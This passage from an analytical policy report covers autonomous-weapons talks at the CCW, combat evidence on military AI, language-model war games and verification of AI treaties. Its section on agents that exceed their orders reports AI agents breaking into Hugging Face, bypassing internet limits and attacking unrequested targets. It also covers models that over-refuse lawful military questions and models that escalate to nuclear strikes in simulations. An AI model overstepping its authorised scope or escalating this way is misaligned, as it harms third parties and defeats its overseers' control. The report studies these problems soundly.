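Neither game fits the declaration in Spain very well, because it had no legal force and an army usually benefits from testing its own weapons. Governments may have worried more about what the declaration could lead to. Hayadan reports that states fear a broad definition of autonomous weapons would limit their forces' freedom of action, and a definition in a voluntary text can reappear later in a treaty.

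### What the experts agreed in September

Early on 5 September 2026, the CCW's experts reached consensus on a set of elements for an instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting three days later, records states' descriptions of the text. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that their users obey the law of war. Under it, people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. Italy's delegate said people could exercise this control directly or indirectly, so a commander who set a weapon's limits in advance might satisfy the text without approving each attack.

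The experts removed many provisions to reach consensus. Earlier drafts called for autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for investigators to be able to trace the weapons' actions. The December 2025 draft also said that weapons should not be able to change their mission significantly without human intervention. Norway and Ireland regretted the removal of such provisions, and of legal reviews of weapons after modification. Brazil complained that the text no longer recognised a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which Brazil considers part of existing law.

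Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

The United States called the result a tremendous accomplishment and said the group needed more time for some issues, including when to review modified weapons. The ICRC replied that states should settle such issues during treaty negotiations instead of using them as a reason for delay. Panama doubted the group was worth keeping if it only repeated ten years of discussion, and proposed cutting any such meetings to five days.

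### The review conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. Before the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. They wanted to agree on a treaty within a year. The United States instead proposed drafting non-binding guidelines over five years.

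Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but delegates had to continue in informal meetings. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. On the Thursday, Russia demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

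Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately delayed the talks, while the American delegation had looked for a compromise. The United States still opposed a binding treaty.

The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiation. The final mandate tells the group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, working by consensus, and to recommend its legal form. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The 2021 mandate had also used "elaborate", but only for "possible measures", whereas the experts now have to produce an instrument.

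That instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration with no legal force. States still have to decide which weapons to prohibit and how much control people must keep over the others. Decisions still require consensus, so Russia or any other party could block a protocol in 2028 too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

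### Who resisted binding rules?

Press accounts differ on some countries' positions. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, includes France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The Guardian's report, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The middle column below relies on the countries' own statements to the September meeting, except for Ukraine.

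| State | Position in September 2026 | Votes and reported positions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Saw no convincing case for new restrictions; each state should choose its own form of human control | Voted against negotiations in October |
| United States | Wanted several more years to work out how existing law applies | Voted against; proposed non-binding guidelines |
| Israel | Stressed that the agreed text does not settle the form of any instrument | Voted against |
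| China | Supported new rules for emerging technologies and a mandate acceptable to all | Abstained; reportedly open to a protocol |
| India | Wanted more time to deliberate and no stigma attached to new technology | Voted against the 2023 resolution, but was not among the five opponents in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Wanted a mandate with broad support; did not call for a treaty | Reportedly preferred a non-binding text |
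| France | Could accept a mandate to negotiate, but was ready to compromise | Promoted a mix of binding and non-binding measures |
| Germany | Wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not specify its legal form | Accounts conflict |
| Ukraine | Made no statement in the debate on autonomous weapons | Reportedly supported or would accept a protocol |

France and Germany were evidently neither leading the campaign for a treaty nor ruling one out. Russia and the United States also differed more than their votes suggest. Russia said new restrictions were unnecessary, while the United States wanted states to agree on specific, nonbinding measures for obeying existing law.

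Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times. While Russia and the United States prevent a treaty, China can say it is open to one without accepting any limits. The United States told the conference that President Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but the discussion did not lead either country to support a binding mandate there.

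LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) also describes Ukraine's reported position. Ukraine depends on drones for its survival, so if the reports are accurate, military need does not automatically lead a state to oppose a treaty. Ukraine may, however, expect that a treaty would allow most of the drones it uses, or that Russia would prevent one anyway.

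### Does existing law suffice?

Russia argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC agrees that the law applies but objects that the September text mostly repeats general principles and does not tell the people who design and use these weapons how to follow them. For example, a rule against indiscriminate attacks does not specify how long a drone may search a town before someone must check on it. Austria adds that countries could interpret the same law differently.

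The United States and the ICRC both want more detail on how the law applies, but they disagree about whether that detail should be binding. Non-binding guidance is quicker to revise when technology changes, but a government can ignore it when a war makes it inconvenient.

Brazil's complaint about the September text is harder to reconcile with Russia's argument. If existing law already prohibits weapons with unpredictable effects, a treaty that repeated the prohibition would not further restrict a state that obeys the law. If a state objects that new wording could go further than the existing rule, then states disagree about what that rule requires, which is a good reason to clarify it.

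Human Rights Watch also warns that autonomous weapons would weaken accountability. War-crimes law generally requires intent, so a commander who reasonably trusted a weapon might not be guilty if it killed civilians by mistake. Many soldiers who make honest mistakes are not guilty either, and the state would remain responsible in both cases. A treaty could narrow this accountability gap by requiring testing and records of each attack. The argument that existing law suffices is weakest against a ban on targeting people, which would deliberately go beyond existing law.

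### Are the definitions too unclear?

For years states could not agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. This was an argument against binding rules, because a vague definition might have prohibited useful missiles or failed to cover dangerous drones. The argument became much weaker in September, with a new definition that even the United States praised as flexible and clear. Colombia and Ireland attached importance to a statement by the group's chair on how to interpret it, which suggests that some disagreement remains.

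It is harder to decide which weapons within the definition are acceptable, and Norway observed that states still have to determine the limits of acceptable autonomy. Treaty negotiators would normally set those limits, so the lack of agreement is a weak reason for refusing to negotiate, though a better one for doubting that they could finish within a year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied to the American five-year proposal that states can agree on treaties in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. That is much easier when the countries that most want the weapon are absent from the talks.

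### Would the law-abiding lose?

The objection that only honest states would obey a treaty is serious here, because a rival could secretly change a weapon's software. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch focus on the danger of having no treaty. In a joint statement with Human Rights Watch, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to open negotiations before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. According to Anews, the UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons.

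These replies weaken the claim that a state keeps its advantage if there is no treaty. A major power may gain from autonomous weapons at first and then face enemies armed with cheap copies. A treaty could reduce that risk by limiting production and sales, although criminals would not obey it. The replies do not remove the fear that a rival army will cheat. That fear is most persuasive as an objection to a ban on targeting people, because cheating on such a ban might bring a real advantage in battle.

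The supporters' sense of urgency also depends on how common these weapons are. Campaigners say that drones able to strike by themselves have appeared in a few conflicts, while experts quoted by the news agency DPA see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a person contributed to an attack. States will find it easier to agree on a ban if use is still rare and armies do not yet depend on the weapons.

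### A strong treaty or a broad one?

Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty that Russia cannot block, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the states that have the most capable autonomous weapons. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen the divisions between states.

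Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the debate has become too focused on whether to have a treaty. Some policymakers he and a colleague studied worry that a modest agreement would use up the chance for a better one. Others think guidance and political declarations can influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. The September text partly supports the second view, since it gave the United States, Russia and China a common definition for the first time. But its deleted paragraphs show how much the supporters gave up to reach that agreement.

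Switzerland and Norway want a binding instrument but would combine it with non-binding measures, much as France proposed in November. States could make the prohibitions binding and put technical advice on testing into guidelines that experts update. This would address the American concern about fast-changing technology, but not Russia's opposition to any new restriction.

A treaty without the major powers would not directly restrain the armies that most worry its supporters. It could still restrict countries that buy drones, supply parts or host foreign forces, and would make autonomous attacks on people harder for governments to present as normal. Its effect would depend heavily on whether advanced weapons makers such as France, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Turkey joined. Those that did would limit their own forces and perhaps their exports. Without any of them, the treaty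 would mostly bind states that had little to give up.

The two-year mandate gives supporters time to find out what these countries would accept. Waiting does harm if armies adopt the weapons in the meantime, and a weak agreement in 2028 could help governments claim they have dealt with the problem. Supporters can limit that risk by drafting the prohibitions now, including those the experts deleted in September, so that another forum could take them up quickly if Russia or the United States blocks a protocol.

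## Do safety limits weaken armed forces?

The governments that met in Geneva argued mostly about law and definitions. How much a limit would weaken an army in combat is a separate question, and only part of the evidence on it comes from real wars. The best evidence is on rules for autonomous weapons, and it comes from Iraq in 2003 and the current war in Ukraine. Researchers have studied use restrictions and built-in limits mostly by testing language models in simulated crises or on lists of military questions. The military effect of a limit on development must still largely be inferred.

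### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. Patriot batteries track objects by radar and fire missiles to intercept them, and they can do much of this automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, investigated and reported that three aircrew died and that the system had misidentified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

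The board found several causes. The electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received little information from other air defence systems, so a crew could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That procedure suited a different war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two mistaken engagements alongside nine correct ones.

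Patriot also did its main job. The board counted eight of its nine missile engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but a rule requiring human approval for every shot would have affected few engagements in Iraq. The board recommended more operator control, along with the software, displays and training to support it.

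The batteries already had operators, so human supervision alone was not enough. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that some of the operators' skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied during 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile system. People with bad information make the same kind of mistake as machines, so a rule on human control does little unless the person has the means and the time to disagree with the software's output.

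The repairs the board wanted were safety measures, and they would have made the coalition stronger because pilots can fly more freely when they trust their own side's missile batteries.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best evidence that autonomy helps in combat concerns terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through its final approach after an operator has picked the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that a unit often needs only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The second claim follows from the first, since a unit needs about eight drones on average for one hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials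 and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

The gain from guidance depends on the pilot's skill. Operators at the front told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Guidance would roughly double the success rate of skilled pilots, while a novice's might increase fivefold. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a drone may hit a tank without striking its weakest point.

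These figures come from interviews, not from a trial in which the same pilots flew with and without guidance, and some interviewees also sell guidance systems. Still, the reported gain is large enough that some of it would remain even if the figures were considerably exaggerated, and other accounts also describe a gain. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said his unit "simply could not hit" one target 20 kilometres away without the software.

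Guidance helps because drones often lose their radio link just before impact. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200–300 metres, according to CSIS, while target recognition software works at about a kilometre on average. The operator can therefore choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Links also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives can break a drone's satellite connection, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

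Ukraine has adopted AI guidance for drones quickly. Breaking Defense, citing the CSIS report, noted that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely used it. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on medium-range drones to 2026. An unnamed defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets, a medium-range attack drone, into Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Rozouvan (2026) reports no hit rate in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, so the figure measures how much Ukraine relies on the software, not how well it works.

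### What full autonomy would add

The reported gain in hit rates does not depend on letting a machine choose whom to attack. In one widely used system that CSIS describes, the pilot flies the drone to the area, confirms the target on a video feed and switches on the target lock. The drone then finishes the attack even if it loses contact with the pilot. A rule requiring a person to approve each target would therefore preserve most of the gain, but a rule requiring a live link until impact would eliminate it.

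No comparable hit rate exists for drones that pick their own targets. CSIS judged in 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Zhluktenko later said that all the systems in use still had a human in the loop. It is hard to check whether a drone such as the Hornet picks its own targets. Janes describes it as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while UNIAN says an operator selects the target first, and "AI guidance and targeting" could mean either.

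Full autonomy would probably add little accuracy. If guided drones already succeed 70–80% of the time, their success rate can rise by at most 20 to 30 percentage points, and there is no obvious reason to think that having humans choose the targets causes most of the failures. Full autonomy would instead let one operator manage more drones and let drones search for targets that nobody had yet seen. That could matter a great deal to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia.

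Soldiers can leave the battlefield and still make the decisions. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled the machines remotely throughout.

Autonomy over long distances also adds risks for the side that uses it. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Rozouvan also relays a claim by a Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency Tass, that Ukraine keeps drones aimed at the most valuable targets under active control. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from an unnamed enemy official, but if it is true, Ukraine itself prefers human control where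 a mistake would waste the most.

### General models in simulated crises

Restrictions on the use of general models could matter more in headquarters, where officers want the models to help them plan, than in drones. Researchers have explored that use by having models play national leaders. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the software fits on cheap chips inside the drone. Drones like these lose little when a developer keeps its large language model out of autonomous weapons.

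*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that several later studies build on. In each run, eight copies of one language model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (neutral, invasion and cyberattack) and ran each combination 10 times. All the models escalated at the start, the level of escalation changed abruptly in some runs, and no model significantly de-escalated over the 14 days.

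The models in the experiment are now obsolete, but the results still offer a useful comparison between models with and without safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and the other two models with safety training did so in about 0.2% of their actions or less. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, did so in about 7%. It also had not been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of safety training. The results do suggest that the training that makes a model refuse some requests also makes it less erratic.

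Newer models behaved more violently in a longer and harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

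All-out nuclear war was rarer, and the headline figures overstate how often a model chose it. A player reached that level three times, but only Gemini did so deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser step, and a rule that simulates accidents replaced it with all-out war.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, the finding should worry a military staff that tests a model in calm conditions and then relies on it in a crisis.

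In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and Scale AI tested eight models with single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each model every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Depending on the model, 8 to 23% of answers to the crisis scenarios threatened or used nuclear weapons, but fewer than 2% used them.

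GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast between its results shows how much experimental design matters. Part of the contrast arises because the chance of nuclear use accumulates over a game. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. GPT-5.2's actual figure was 64%, so Payne's rules and scenarios, or the pressure of a continuing contest, probably explain much of the rest.

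The more practical result from Jensen and colleagues is that models often answered the same crisis question differently when asked again. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions, and for 24% of them it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model would repeat its answer. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines.

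### What the simulations cannot show

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that it is premature to restrict such models because of results like these. They repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with one small model and ran each condition 10 times. When they told the model to consider de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it took no nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%.

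Their experiment shows that good instructions help, but also that behaviour changes easily. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much less aggressive, other words could presumably make it more so. Jensen and colleagues summarise an experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Armed forces could require tested instructions and low randomness, but that would itself be a mild restriction on use.

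Elbaum and Panter concede that their game did not measure whether countries achieved any aim other than avoiding escalation. A lower score could mean that a country handled the crisis better, or that it let a rival win. Without a measure of success, nobody can tell from these experiments how much military advantage a country loses through restraint.

There is also little evidence comparing models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, and their models could not consult allies, signal privately or ask for more information. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with human results in simulations of four real crises. The models chose much as people did at first but diverged in later rounds, and their explanations stressed stability and cooperation. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim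 that language models favour aggression. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also cautions that it does not draw a direct parallel between models and human leaders or states.

A model could also give bad advice without escalating a war, for example by recommending unlawful attacks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) therefore adapts Rivera's design to study legal and moral harm.

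The missing experiment would compare the decisions of officers who have a model with those of officers who don't. Officers might catch a model's bad advice, or they might trust it as the Patriot crews trusted their software. Claims about the benefits of military AI are also untested. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* expects AI to improve targeting and speed up decisions, and mentions systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians, but it does not measure any of these effects. Restricting the use of general models for nuclear or strategic advice therefore has a plausible benefit, but what armed forces would lose is unknown.

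### What refusals cost

Built-in limits have a more obvious drawback, because a model that refuses a lawful question doesn't help the soldier who asked it. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans wrote the questions, choosing ones that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. GPT-5.2 answered 4% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 47% and DeepSeek's R1 67%. One Amazon model refused 98%.

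This supports the worry that persuaded the appeals court in Washington, that a trained restriction might stop a model from doing legitimate military work. It does not show how often that would happen, because the veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse. If such questions made up 5% of an officer's requests, a model that refused 95% of them and answered everything else would refuse just under 5% of all requests. The study also tested publicly available models, while armed forces can buy versions with looser settings, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable.

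The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce refusals without abandoning safety training. Doing so may also have little effect on a model's performance at other work. When the researchers removed most refusals from one of their own models, the share of questions it answered rose from 3% to 70%, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. This gives no sign that the refusals had limited its general ability, although the removal process may have done damage that hid a small benefit.

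FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse. Such a model would help a soldier who needs information about a terrorist tactic to defend against it, but it would equally help an intruder who gained access to the system or an officer giving an unlawful order. Their test counts every refusal as a failure, so it does not measure the benefit of refusals that prevent harm. An armed force would need to weigh that benefit against the harm done when a model refuses legitimate requests.

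### Agents that exceed their orders

Armed forces have much more reason to want built-in limits that stop a model from doing things its user has not authorised. Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers had not yet made such limits reliable.

The largest occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation the following month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. If so, they were pursuing their assigned goal by means nobody had approved.

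In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month Reuters relayed a report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

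Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in a simulated network with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, was 6.3%. Because the test did not include the full safeguards, the results do not predict how often the released product would behave this way.

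*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 simulation in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The real incidents are better evidence about whether agents exceed their orders, because they involved working computer systems, though the simulation is more relevant to what would be at stake in military use.

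A commander would not want an AI agent that acts outside its orders. An agent told to disable one air defence network might also break into a neutral country's computers, and that country could treat the intrusion as an attack. It might reveal a secret operation or keep fighting after a ceasefire. Hundreds of agents that share a fault, or persuade one another to join in, could do all this before the commander's staff noticed. Any of this would harm the planned operation even if every attack succeeded.

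A defence official could reply that war sometimes justifies imperfect weapons. Artillery also misses, and a losing state may accept an unreliable agent that gives it a chance. But artillery crews can estimate how far a shell may stray. The equivalent boundary for an agent is its authorised scope, and an agent that sometimes ignores that scope has no comparable limit on where it could do damage.

### Does control require a slower pace?

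The incidents make a strong case for better control, but developers could respond without a legal limit on how fast anyone develops AI. They could give agents fewer permissions, isolate them properly or keep a person in charge of each important step. They could also withhold one unreliable model while continuing research, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A military that wants obedient agents could even argue that more research is needed to make them obey.

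The argument for slowing down also assumes that abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. The British figures fit that assumption, since the newer model went beyond its task more than four times as often as the older one. But two models in one test do not establish a trend, and a more capable model may succeed at attacks that a weaker one attempts and fails. If later models show the same pattern with all their safeguards on, the case for a slower pace will be much stronger.

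Poor control can also slow development. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools. A developer that had solved the problem earlier would not have lost that time, so a safety requirement may slow development less than it first appears to.

The loss of combat effectiveness from a development limit is harder to estimate. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would barely affect Ukraine's drone software, because its models are small and its engineers build on open-source tools. Most proposed limits on AGI would therefore leave the largest measured advantage from military AI intact. Delay would affect general models more, but the war games did not test whether a newer model helps a country win, and the refusal tests counted answers without checking whether they were correct.

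Cyber operations are the most likely exception. The British test that revealed GPT-6 Astra's disobedience also revealed an ability that many armed forces would want, and a limit that prevented such a model from being trained would have denied them that ability. If only one side accepted the limit, it could fall behind in the field where general models already seem most useful as weapons. The size of that loss would depend on whether an agent that chooses some of its own targets is an asset at all.

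The table sets out the costs and gains for a force that accepts each kind of limit.

| Kind of limit | Cost in combat | Gain | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Small in hit rate if a person approves the target before the link fails; large if the rule demands a link until impact or approval of every defensive shot in a mass attack | Fewer attacks on friendly forces and civilians, if operators have good information and training | Fairly good: an official inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns and consistent reports from Ukraine, but no controlled trial of guidance and no hit rates for full autonomy |
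| Use restrictions | Unknown for advice to commanders; small for current Ukrainian drones, which use other software | Protection from advice that changes between runs or escalates under pressure | Weak: many simulated crises, but no test with and without a model in a real staff |
| Built-in limits | Lost answers to some lawful questions; share of all requests unknown | Fewer extreme actions, and agents that stay within their orders | Mixed: one company's test of refusals, and real incidents that show the danger of weak control |
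| Development limits | Little for today's drones; possibly large in cyber operations if a rival does not accept the same limit | More time to make agents controllable, if developers use it for that | Very weak: inference from other kinds of evidence |

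## Could rival states agree on limits and verify them?

Whether rival states could agree on a limit to AI development depends heavily on whether inspectors could catch cheating. Technical work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that inspectors could track new chips and find most very large data centres. They would have much more trouble with small hidden clusters, research ideas and the software in weapons.

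*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state used its declared computers as it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and smaller projects are harder to police.

### Chips and data centres

Few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies supply their high-speed memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

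Tracking new chips would not find those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could probably trace many of the others, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

The supply chain may also become less concentrated. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they are allowed to buy because China was developing its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) warned that export controls can speed up a country's efforts to make its own chips. Controls that slow China now could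 therefore make a later treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would need access to more Chinese factories.

To find existing chips, inspectors would look for the buildings that house them. A cluster equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on the small building that houses it. In a test, one program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

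| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | What an outsider could notice | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month | 10 months |
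| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years |

The times are based on each chip sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. At that speed, a hidden cluster at the limit of satellite detection would pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill in about a month. A state that deliberately concealed its chips could hide a larger cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but they rely on one public study of satellite detection, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

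Detection would also get harder each year. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. By then, it would fit in a building that looks ordinary in satellite images.

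### Training runs and research

Inspectors would need to know what the chips in a known data centre were doing. The operator would declare its models, code and data. Security features in the chips, or devices attached to the network between them, would record the chips' activity. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They would also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity used.

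Baker and colleagues consider this achievable but warn that a determined state could probably get around the chip features and attached devices until engineers have developed and tested them much further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, or divide one training run among several small data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run to splitting bank transactions to keep each one below the reporting threshold.

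One possible defence is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need faster connections than running finished models does. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken that defence. If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator could switch off the chips while they watched. This would work technically, but a government would be reluctant to switch off machines that its hospitals or banks relied on.

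States could also get information from people through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage, which need little new technology. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These programmes would probably work better in an American company than in a secret Chinese military project, where an informant would risk far more.

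Research is the hardest part of AI development to monitor. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters, which are easier to find. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so a treaty could station inspectors at their workplaces, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Inspectors would help less once AI systems do most of the research, because a secret project could copy those systems instead of recruiting people.

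### What a model will do

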